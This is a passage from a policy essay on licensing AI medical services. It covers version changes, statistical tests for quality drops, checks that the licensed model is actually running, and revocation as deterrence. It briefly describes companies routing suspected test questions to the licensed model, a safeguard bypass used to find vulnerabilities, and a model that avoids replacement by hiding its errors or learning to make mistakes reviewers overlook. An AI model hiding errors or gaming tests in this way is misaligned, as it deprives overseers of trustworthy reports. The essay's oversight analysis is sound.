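The simplest rule ties the license to one version and forbids changes. Developers make this possible by selling access to versions labeled by date, which stay fixed when newer ones come out. A hospital that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can keep it as long as it likes, but a company that rents a model can use it only until the developer retires it.

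Freezing licensed models would have kept the flattering GPT-4o away from patients, but it would also delay safety improvements. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that met its standards rose from 77 to 91 percent. If a therapy service had ten such conversations a day and had to wait 90 days for permission to switch, about 126 more people would get a bad reply, by OpenAI's measure, than if the service had switched at once.

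A frozen model also keeps recommending whatever was good practice when it was trained, unless someone updates the guidelines and drug databases it consults. Those updates would change the system too. Freezing only the weights would be more practical, but the office would then be relying on the quality of the databases.

#### Re-examine every version

Repeating an exam takes little work once the questions exist, so a licensing office could retest a model after every change to its weights or instructions.

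Supervised practice is much harder to repeat. If Doctronic changed models as often as OpenAI released them, each model would handle about 180 renewals, at the pilot's pace so far, before being replaced. Even if reviewers found no serious errors in those 180 cases, they could rule out only a serious-error rate above about 1.7 percent. If the state restarted supervised practice with every model, it would learn little about any of them.

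An office could avoid part of this by running the new version in shadow mode on current patients while the old version made the decisions. If the company had kept the records of the renewals that physicians reviewed, the office could also run the new version on those records and send reviewers only the cases where the two versions disagreed. A rerun would not show whether the new version asks better or worse questions, though, because the records would already contain the patients' answers.

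#### Approve a plan of changes in advance

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorize planned changes to a medical device in advance. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA explained what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. It has authorized plans through all three of its main routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive.

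A plan has three parts. The company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, separately and together. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. It also asks whether updates will be automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every site will get the same one.

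In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a program watches the vital signs of patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The company wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Before releasing the new version, the company must show that false alarms have fallen significantly and that the program still detects emergencies as well as the original device, within a margin fixed in the plan. If the new version fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the result and keep the change out of the product.

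If the retrained program turned out to predict instability before it begins, the company would have to return to the FDA before advertising that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

The example works because the device does one task and the company trains the model itself. A company that rents a general model would have trouble writing such a plan. The FDA asks how the company will collect training data, retrain the model and keep the test cases separate, and the company may not know any of this for the next version of GPT. The company could offer to test whatever the developer releases, but switching to an unknown model is hardly a specific change.

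The company also does the testing and keeps the records, and the FDA does not intend to review changes again if they followed the plan. A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of the product or a court order, but only if the agency finds out. Bressman's digital boards could adopt this kind of plan and have an independent laboratory run the tests.

An unexpected safety problem also fits badly, because the company did not plan for it. The FDA asks companies to consider criteria for going back to an earlier version. That would have been enough in April 2025, when restoring the old GPT-4o solved most of the problem, but it does not help if the earlier version has the same fault.

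#### Re-examine after a substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system only after a "substantial modification". A change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the law's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after its release do not count if the provider described them in advance, an exemption similar to the FDA's plan. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of a provider.

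When the Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, the assessor issues a certificate. The certificate can last up to five years for AI in products such as medical devices, and up to four years for the other high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. The assessor can renew it after another review, or suspend or withdraw it. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider assesses its own system and receives no certificate.

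EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these requirements from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody has yet seen how companies will interpret "substantial".

The rule spares companies from reporting minor changes such as corrected typos. But replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 in a prescription service doesn't change the service's purpose, so whether the company must report it depends on whether it affects accuracy or safety. To find out, the company has to test the new version, which is most of the work of re-examining it. A company that would rather not find such an effect has an incentive to test lightly. Several small changes could also add up to a large one, even if none of them is substantial by itself.

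| Rule | Main cost | What it can miss | What happens to an urgent safety fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | Patients get an older model | Changes in patients, data and medical knowledge | Waits for a new license |
| Re-examine every version | Repeated supervised practice | Faults the exam doesn't test | Waits for the exam |
| Approve a plan in advance | Detailed planning before release | Poor testing by the company | Goes ahead if it is in the plan |
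| Re-examine after a substantial modification | Disputes over what is substantial | Small changes that accumulate | Goes ahead if the company judges it minor |

An office could remove much of the delay by letting companies make some changes immediately and report them the same day. These might include returning to a version that had already passed, switching off a function, or sending more patients to a clinician. Even cautious changes like these can do harm. For example, a rural clinic with no doctor has few places to send people. The office should therefore still test each change within a few weeks. Companies should wait for the evidence before making a change that lets the AI do more.

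Routine updates need a different approach. It is probably most sensible to require an automatic exam for every change, since it costs little, and new supervised cases when the company replaces the model or adds a task. The office would still have to work out how many exam questions it needs to notice that a new version is worse.

### Detecting a small drop in quality

Suppose a state licenses a version that answered 285 of 300 exam questions correctly, or 95 percent. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the version's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 92.5 to 97.5 percent. For safety-critical uses, Saparning would require the bottom of such a range, not just the score, to clear the threshold. This version would then fail a threshold of 93 percent.

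If an update lowers a model's true accuracy from 95 to 94 percent, the model will make about 10,000 more errors over a million decisions. If each version answered a separate set of 300 questions, a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level would detect the drop only about 13 percent of the time.

To detect it 80 percent of the time, the number of questions each version must answer is

(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 0.01² ≈ 6,400.

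The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the two scores vary by luck. The last term is the square of the one-point drop, so detecting a half-point drop would take roughly four times as many questions.

Giving both versions the same questions removes much of the luck from the comparison, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose that, of all the questions, 2.5 percent are ones only the old version gets right and 1.5 percent are ones only the update gets right. The versions then differ on 4 percent of questions, and the office needs about 6.2 × 0.04 / 0.01², or 2,500, questions to detect the one-point drop. Using the same questions saves less when the update changes more of the model's answers.

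Reusing questions also gives a developer more chances to learn what the test rewards, and the FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. An office that used new questions each time would have to give them to the old version too, so it would need the old version to remain available.

#### Proving that a version is not worse

Failing to find a drop in score is poor evidence that there was none, especially on a test of 300 questions. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the company. The office sets a margin beforehand, say one point, and the new version passes only if the data rule out a drop that large.

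If each version answers 300 separate questions, the new one would have to score about two points higher than the old one to show that it was not one point worse. If the two were equally good at 95 percent, each version would need to answer about 5,900 questions to have an 80 percent chance of passing. A small exam therefore puts whichever side has to prove or disprove a drop, the state or the company, at a disadvantage.

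Statistics can't determine how much worse an update can acceptably perform. Nobody has settled that margin for sepsis programs, or even how accurate they must be. A licensing office could reasonably allow a one-point drop in recognizing rashes but no detectable drop in recognizing heart attacks.

#### Ten small steps down

Losses within the margin can also add up. If a state compares each update only with the one before it and allows a one-point drop each time, a model that starts at 95 percent accuracy can fall to 85 percent after ten updates. Every update would have met the standard, but the model would make three times as many errors as the version that earned the license.

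The full ten-point fall is unlikely, because a version exactly one point worse would pass the test only 5 percent of the time. But with 5,900 questions for each version, an update that was half a point worse would pass about a third of the time. With four times as many questions, it would pass about 80 percent of the time, because the extra questions make it easier to establish that the drop is within the margin. Ten half-point drops would add up to five points.

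Comparing every update with the first licensed version keeps small drops from adding up, because no update can then score much more than one point below that version. But it allows larger drops after a model improves. If the first version scored 95 percent and a later one reaches 98, the next could fall to 94.5 and still be acceptable.

The FDA's approach is to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one. Federal law also protects the original baseline when a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a change plan. The competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, before any changes under the plan.

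These comparisons need an old version that still runs. If a company rents its model, the developer may have retired the old version. The office could save the old version's answers to a fixed set of questions, but it couldn't test that version on new questions later.

#### The same score with different errors

Two versions of a model can both score 95 percent but misdiagnose different patients. After an update, a model might start recognizing lupus and stop recognizing appendicitis, with no change in its average score. A licensing office could test each condition separately, but if it used a 5 percent significance level for each of 200 conditions, an update that was no worse at any of them would still fail about ten tests by chance. The office would have to repeat the failed tests with new cases before blocking an update.

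An update can also introduce errors that clinicians don't expect. Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse. Users learn when to distrust a system, and an update that makes new kinds of errors leaves some of that knowledge wrong. A nurse who has learned to double-check the AI's pediatric doses won't know to start checking its doses for kidney patients if an update makes those less reliable. Companies should tell clinicians where a new version is worse, even if it is better overall.

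### Checking that the licensed model is the one running

Licensing assumes that patients use the version the office tested. But a company might switch to a cheaper model, or the developer might change the model without telling the company.

The most direct way to check whether a model has changed is with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If someone changes even one of the billions of weights, the hash changes too. At the exam, the office would record one hash for the weights and another for the instructions, and an inspector could later recalculate both. This works well when a hospital holds the weights, but when they are on a developer's servers, the inspector sees only a hash that the developer supplies. Some recent AI chips can produce a signed statement of what software a machine has loaded, which would let an inspector rely on the chip maker instead of the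 developer.

Saparning proposes a digital certificate that includes an expiration date, the current status and a hash of all the evidence behind an approval, so that a hospital or insurer could check it automatically. The hash would prevent anyone from quietly replacing the evidence, but the certificate would not show that the clinic's server is running the model that the evidence describes.

Signed logs come closer. For each decision, the system would record the time, the model version, the instructions and the data it received, and sign the entry so that later changes were detectable. If the company sent the office a hash of the whole log every night, the company couldn't rewrite last month's entries without detection after a patient was harmed. It could still write false entries initially, but that would be fraud, which a former employee might report.

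An office can also test a service from outside by asking it the same questions many times and comparing the spread of answers with a reference sample. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 services that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Some differences may have come from methods that make a model cheaper to run. With about ten answers to each question, the test typically caught an altered model 77 percent of the time.

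Meta publishes its weights, so the researchers could generate their own reference sample. For a closed model, the licensing office could collect one at the exam and repeat the test every week. The test questions should look like ordinary patients' messages. Otherwise, the company could send suspected test questions to the licensed model and patients' messages to a cheaper one.

Partial substitution is harder to catch. If the company used the cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, the difference in the answers would be a tenth as large, and the office would need about a hundred times as many samples to detect it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text struggle with subtle or deliberately hidden substitutions. Outside testing is good for finding careless changes, such as Anthropic's routing error, but an office that suspects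 fraud would need the logs and the power to inspect the servers.

### The Cicero Act's snapshot rule

The Cicero Institute's model bill deals with changing software mainly through records. Version 2.0 of the bill requires a licensed company to keep an unalterable "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every software version it uses with patients, including the weights, decision logic and instructions. The company must keep each snapshot for two years so that the state can "replay" the logic behind a particular patient's care.

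The Act then exempts any component the company can't access, and gives general-purpose large language models from other companies as an example. The January draft, the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), had no such exemption.

The exemption exists because a start-up that rents GPT-6 can't save weights that OpenAI won't give it. The January rule would have limited licenses to companies that owned their models or used ones with downloadable weights. But the exemption leaves the most important component, the weights, out of the record. In the case of the woman whose blood pressure prescription the AI renewed despite her high potassium, the state could recover the company's instructions and perhaps the software that fetched her lab results. If the developer had since retired the model, the state could not run the decision again.

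A model change also affects the rule against steering patients to a company's own pharmacy. If an audit finds that an AI recommends an affiliate unusually often, the company can use its snapshots to show that objective data, such as a lower price, drove the choice. A snapshot without the model would contain the instructions but not the part of the system that weighed them.

Even a complete snapshot might not reproduce a decision. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the servers were handling different numbers of other requests at the same time. The researchers fixed this and got 1,000 identical answers, though the model ran more slowly. A state that wanted an exact replay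 would have to require a similar fix. Otherwise it could run the case a few hundred times and see how often the model made the dangerous choice, which might be more useful to a regulator.

The two-year period is short as well. The Act requires companies to keep malpractice coverage for the full period in which a patient can sue, plus a year. In many states patients have two years or more to sue, and often longer if they discover the injury late or were children at the time. A company could therefore still be insured against a patient's claim after it had legally deleted the evidence.

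The snapshots help an investigation after harm, but version 2.0 does not explicitly require a company to tell the state about a new version or have it examined. It limits the AI to acts consistent with the specifications, training data and performance that the company submitted, so a company that swapped its model might be practicing outside its license, but the director would have no routine way to learn of the swap. The Cicero Institute's summary relies on annual performance reports and monitoring for "model drift", and the director can suspend a license if the data show that safety has declined. At the 2026 pace of releases, a company could use four different models between reports, and a yearly average could hide a bad model that ran for two months.

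Two additions would fix most of this. The company could notify the state before it changes the model and provide test results for the old and new versions on the same questions. The state could also license only services whose developer agrees to preserve each version for as long as a patient can sue, and to rerun disputed cases for investigators on its own machines, without handing over the weights. This condition is realistic, since Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists.

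## Whether the threat of revocation would change behavior

Revoking a license can stop a harmful service, and the threat of revocation can deter companies from cutting corners, but either effect can occur without the other. A state that closed a prescription service the day after a fatal error would protect the remaining patients even if the company had never worried about losing its license. A company that worried a great deal might test its software so well that the state never had to act.

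### When the threat outweighs the savings

For a company that thinks only about money, the threat works if

chance of detection × chance of revocation once detected × loss from revocation > gain from cutting corners.

Suppose an AI service that renews prescriptions makes a profit of $2 million a month. The company could save $3 million by skipping most of the tests before it switches to a new model. The state has a 20 percent chance of finding out and would revoke the license in half of those cases, so the chance of losing the license is 10 percent.

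If the license covers only one model version, the company might obtain a license for a successor in three months. It would lose $6 million in profit. A 10 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $0.6 million, so skipping the tests is still cheaper. If the state instead bars all the company's AI services for 24 months, the expected loss is $4.8 million, and testing is cheaper.

| Time without a license | Lost profit | Expected loss at a 10% chance | Chance needed to outweigh $3 million |
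|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $6 million | $0.6 million | 50% |
| 12 months | $24 million | $2.4 million | 12.5% |
| 24 months | $48 million | $4.8 million | 6.3% |

If the chance is 10 percent, the company has to lose its license for more than 15 months for the threat to work. This is a serious problem for proposals to license a model version, because developers replaced their leading models every few months in 2026. A board might finish its investigation just as the company was about to retire the version.

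Careful companies have accidents too, so the strength of the threat depends on how much skipping the tests raises a company's chance of losing its license. If the state would revoke the licenses of 4 percent of careful companies and 10 percent of careless ones, skipping the tests adds only 6 percentage points. The 24-month bar would then cost a careless company an extra $2.9 million on average, slightly less than it saved by skipping the tests. A regulator therefore weakens its threat if it punishes every bad outcome without asking whether the company took reasonable care.

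A two-year bar is also not much of a threat to a start-up that will run out of money in six months unless it launches. Its owners might close the company and apply again under another name. The Cicero Institute's bill requires criminal background checks on the main owners, but those checks would not show the loss of an AI license. A state could prevent this by refusing applications from anyone who had controlled a barred company.

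Managers rarely do these calculations, and they may respond more to one part of the formula than another. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that people respond much more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. If that holds for companies, inspecting more logs would deter them more than lengthening the ban. Detection doesn't guarantee a penalty. Utah's medical board asked for a suspension of the Doctronic pilot, but the agencies with the power to suspend it declined.

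### Who has something to lose

For the threat of revocation to change behavior, the loss has to fall on someone who can prevent the error. If a state revokes a company's license, the developer whose model it rents loses one customer, which a firm the size of OpenAI or Google would barely notice. A large hospital chain could demand a contract that makes the developer share the loss, but a small clinic service probably couldn't. Revoking the core license that Bressman and colleagues propose would affect every service built on the model, so it would threaten the developer much more.

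A physician has the most to lose relative to what she could gain. Her license is worth decades of income, while skipping a check might save her a few minutes, so even a small chance of revocation should make her careful. But Utah agreed not to discipline the physicians in Doctronic's pilot merely for relying on the AI, and Cicero's bill gives medical directors similar protection from liability. These protections weaken the threat for the people most likely to respond to it.

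A state could instead hold the medical director responsible for a few things she controls. Britain has done something like this in banking since 2016. Banks there must name a senior manager for each important area of the business, and regulators can fine or ban that manager. A medical director could sign a statement that each new model had passed its tests, and the medical board could discipline her if she knew that it hadn't. She would then have a strong reason to insist on the tests.

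### How often medical boards take serious action

Licensing proposals borrow their disciplinary system from medicine, where serious penalties are rare. The consumer group Public Citizen counts actions that clearly affect a physician's ability to practice, a definition it set out in Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2019-2021*. Its later edition, Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, found large differences between states. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 physicians and Indiana's took 0.17, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*

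California was near the middle in an earlier ranking, with 0.83 serious disciplinary actions per 1,000 physicians a year. At that rate, a physician would have about a 2.5 percent chance of serious discipline over a 30-year career. The chance would be about 5 percent in Ohio and 0.5 percent in Indiana. The true chances are somewhat lower, since boards discipline some physicians more than once.

Robert Oshel, who helped write the rankings, told The Hospitalist that the differences between states come from how boards enforce the law, how much physicians dominate them and how little money some boards have. Public Citizen calls many boards "dangerously lax" in *State Medical Boards' Enforcement Against Doctor Misconduct Appears 'Dangerously Lax'*. The group sees no reason to believe that physicians in one state are more likely to be incompetent than those in another, though a low rate could also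 mean that a state has better physicians.

That assumption is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that discipline deters. Ohio's board acts more than ten times as often as Indiana's. If the threat of discipline greatly affected physicians' behavior, Indiana's physicians should be noticeably worse. Either they are worse, and the ranking understates the problem, or differences in discipline on this scale don't change behavior much. We can't tell which from the rankings, because they count penalties rather than injuries to patients.

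Other research gives some reason to value removing physicians from practice. Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1 percent of American physicians accounted for 32 percent of paid malpractice claims over a decade. Removing or retraining a few physicians could therefore prevent many injuries, even if the threat had no effect on the rest. Grant and Alfred found in 2007 that physicians whom boards had disciplined were much more likely than others to face discipline later. That could mean the first penalty did little to change their behavior, or that boards watched them more closely afterward.

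An AI company's careless mistakes are probably more likely to be discovered than a physician's. In a large study of New York hospitals published in 1991, fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim, so a physician who makes one careless mistake will usually not face a claim. But if one flaw in a model injures 40 patients and each has a 2 percent chance of filing a claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent. The company's logs could then reveal the other injuries.

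### Cruise's driverless cars

California has already taken permits away from a company whose software did work that once required a licensed person. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

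The next day, Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned about it from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test cars without a driver and to offer the public rides in them, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation as separate grounds and gives no end date for the suspension. The order worked immediately as protection. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

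Cruise never regained the permits, so the suspension had much the same effect as a revocation. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In its announcement, GM (2024) blamed the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and did not mention the suspension. The lost year can't have helped Cruise compete, but the business was also losing money heavily. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reports that GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016.

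Cruise had strong financial reasons to keep its permits, yet it gave regulators an incomplete account. The threat of revocation gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide any that happen. The penalty for concealment therefore has to be clearly worse than the penalty for the accident. California's rules allow for this, since misrepresentation is by itself a ground for suspension.

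The criminal penalty was trivial by comparison. Cruise also sent federal investigators a crash report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The fine equaled about four hours of the more than $1 billion a year that GM expected to save by restructuring Cruise. The agreement also required a safety compliance program and annual reports for three years, and prosecutors noted that the employees responsible no longer worked at Cruise.

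The DMV had hesitated to act before the accident. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency vehicles and collided with a fire truck, the department's only formal penalties were suspension and revocation, and it instead negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The document lists only one other driverless car developer that has lost a permit, Pony.ai, which lost it after a test car hit a road divider in 2021. Regulators traced that crash to small rounding errors in the software and accepted the company's correction.

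A narrower threat against Tesla did change its conduct. From May 2021 the company advertised its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", although a person had to supervise them. After the state filed accusations against Tesla's licenses in November 2023, the company added "(Supervised)" to the "Full Self-Driving" name. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that Tesla had 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars. Tesla dropped the name from its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that the company would avoid the suspension.

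The threat worked because the penalty was nearly certain by then and complying was easy. But almost five years had passed since the advertisements began. Deterrence depends on what companies expect beforehand, and Tesla had evidently not expected much of a penalty.

### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

The US government has also forced a developer to withdraw AI models, using export controls rather than revoking a license. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners working on defense against cyberattacks. On June 12 the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as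 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the bypass technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

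The episode shows that a government can stop a widely used model quickly when one company controls access to it. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because Anthropic had already tested its safeguards for thousands of hours with the US and British governments and others. Anthropic did change its conduct afterward, promising the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards and setting up a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

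The order may have affected other companies too. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, under protest. That might be deterrence, but OpenAI already had a voluntary testing agreement with the government and might have complied anyway.

Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt nearly every new model, since outsiders can probably bypass any model's safeguards in some narrow way. The company had an interest in saying so, but the argument fits the deterrence condition. If the government would withdraw a careful developer's model on the same evidence as a careless one's, the threat gives neither developer a reason to spend more on safeguards. The threat might also reward developers for discouraging researchers from looking for faults.

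### Fair procedure and emergency stops

A regulator that acts quickly will sometimes stop a safe service, but waiting for a full hearing will leave patients exposed if the service is dangerous. California suspended Cruise first and gave it 60 days to request a hearing, which would not pause the suspension. The order included an account of what had happened, the rules that applied and what Cruise had to demonstrate before it could resume.

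Anthropic received much less explanation. The letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and the company said it had at first seen only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The Cicero Institute's bill would let a company contest any penalty through the state's ordinary administrative procedure and then in court, and the director would have to support the decision with written findings. The bill does not explicitly provide for emergency suspension. Many states' general procedural laws let agencies suspend a license before a hearing when public safety requires it, so the director could probably do so, but a law about software that treats thousands of patients should state this power explicitly. For example, it could let the director suspend a license immediately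 for two weeks, with written reasons, and require a hearing before any extension.

Existing rules also give little guidance on restarting a service. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven had binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume. A licensing board would need rules on all three. In the lisinopril case, it might order the company to keep its logs, reconnect the service to the laboratory's results and pass a test on past cases with high potassium.

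### Services that are hard to withdraw

The more patients use a service, the more harm a state can do by closing it. Suppose 100,000 patients renew their blood pressure drugs through an AI every three months, which is about 1,100 renewals a day. If physicians took over and spent five minutes on each renewal, the work would occupy about 12 of them full time. A shortage of physicians may be why these patients chose the service.

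Sometimes withdrawal would do more harm than the fault. If the fault seriously injures one patient in every 5,000 renewals, and the service handles 100,000 renewals in three months, 20 people will be hurt in that time. Suppose closing the service would leave a tenth of its patients without pills for several weeks, and one in 1,000 of those would have a stroke or heart attack as a result. That is 10 people, so the state should close the service. If closing it would leave 30 percent without pills, 30 people would have a stroke or heart attack, and the state would do better to keep the service running with extra checks while it arranges replacements.

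A company that knows it would be hard to replace has less to fear from the threat of revocation. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing the investigation into Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, which left four large firms to audit most of the biggest American corporations. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. That year one of the four, KPMG, admitted fraud in selling tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges in return for $456 million, and many observers thought they were unwilling to risk leaving only three large firms.

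The same could happen with AI. Waymo provides more than a million driverless trips a month in California, so suspending it would disrupt far more people than suspending Cruise did. Fable 5 was much easier to withdraw. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, and users could return to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect.

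A state could preserve its ability to withdraw a medical service by requiring a tested replacement before the service grew large. The replacement could be the previously licensed version, kept ready to run. Anthropic already does something similar when Fable 5's filter blocks an individual request, sending it to an older model. But the previous version might share the fault that led to the withdrawal, so a very large service should also have a backup from a different developer and enough clinicians on contract to handle urgent cases.

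### Wind-down plans

The Cicero Institute's bill would require every licensed company to have a state-approved plan for closing, whether because of insolvency, revocation or a decision to leave the market. The company would have to name an organization to receive its patients' data and transfer the data within 72 hours in a format that other systems can read. It would also have to keep money in escrow, or post a bond, to pay for the transfer. If the company failed to follow its plan, the director could seize its consumer protection bond and carry out the plan.

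This is a good start, and more detailed than most other proposals for licensing AI, but it deals mainly with records. A patient whose pills run out needs someone to renew the prescription, and the bill does not expressly require the company to find anyone. The minimum consumer protection bond of $50,000 would also come to only 50 cents each for 100,000 patients, barely enough to send each of them a letter.

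A fuller plan would rank patients by how soon they need care and how dangerous a gap would be. The company could pay clinicians in advance to take over the most urgent cases for 90 days. Many states already let pharmacists dispense a short emergency supply when they can't reach a prescriber, and a state could extend that rule to patients of an AI service that has closed. If the fault allowed it, the company could close the service in stages, refusing new patients first and ending renewals last.

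A cheap wind-down also makes revocation more likely, because officials have less reason to avoid revoking the license. The company would have to pay for the wind-down plan in advance and might complain about the cost, but a service that can't close safely probably shouldn't become large.

### Making a revocation reach every copy

Revoking a physician's license requires one person to stop working, but copies of an AI model may be running in many places. Perez warns that stopping a system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. How hard it is to stop every copy depends mostly on who holds the weights.

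If the developer runs every copy of a model, it can turn them all off, though other companies may also sell access to it. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reopened its own services on July 1 and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as soon as possible. A state that revoked a license would need a list of these outlets. If hospitals have downloaded the weights, no company can switch those copies off, so the regulator has to reach each hospital.

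A public register would help them find out. Saparning would publish each revocation in a shared, tamper-evident log, so that hospitals, insurers and regulators all saw the same status. The database of disciplined models that Bressman and colleagues propose could serve the same purpose if software could read it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would register each AI system to a legally responsible person and check the rules that govern it at the moment it acts, so a revoked system would fail its next check.

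Web browsers show how such checks can fail. A secure website has a certificate that its issuer can revoke, a system Saparning partly borrows from. For years, though, most browsers accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the server that listed revoked ones, so an attacker who blocked the connection could keep using a stolen certificate. If a clinic's AI did the same, it could keep running after its license was revoked whenever it was offline. If the AI instead stopped whenever it lost the connection, an outage could leave patients without care. A license that renewed automatically every day would be a reasonable compromise, because the clinic could work through a short outage and a revoked system would stop within a day.

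An operator who controls the computer could still remove the check. For prescriptions, the state could enforce the decision better at pharmacies, which have to fill them. If pharmacies refused every prescription that carried a revoked service's identification number, no copy of the service could prescribe, wherever it ran. Advice reaches the user directly, so for services that only give advice, the state would have to rely on penalties against the companies that offer them.

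So far, people have rarely stopped AI systems that caused harm. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening. Some of these harms, such as a single false statement, were over before anyone could intervene, so not every case was a regulatory failure. Where a stop was possible, the obstacle in cases of false information and economic harm was mostly that nobody had the legal authority, which licensing could supply. For systems that act on their own, it was mostly that nobody had the technical means, which a license would supply only if the state tested the shutdown before granting it.

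### Incentives for the model

A model has no income, career or reputation to lose, so the threat of revocation can't work on it the way it does on a physician. Telling a model that it might lose its license could change its answers, as other changes to its instructions do. But the company could get a more useful result by giving it a specific instruction, such as to check a patient's potassium level before renewing lisinopril.

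Developers influence a model's conduct mainly through training. They can collect cases it got wrong and train the next version to avoid those mistakes, without any threat. They need to set the penalties in training as carefully as the scoring of an exam. If they penalize dangerous renewals heavily and unnecessary referrals not at all, the model will learn to refer almost everyone. If they penalize only the mistakes that reviewers notice, they may teach it to make mistakes that reviewers overlook. A model disposed to avoid replacement might also hide its errors, so a regulator should judge it by patients' outcomes and independent logs, not by its own reports.

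Revocation can still affect what developers train a model to do. If a company could lose its whole line of medical services because its model was flattering or overconfident, it would have a reason to look for those faults before release, even if fixing them made the model less popular.

### Damages, insurance and narrower licenses

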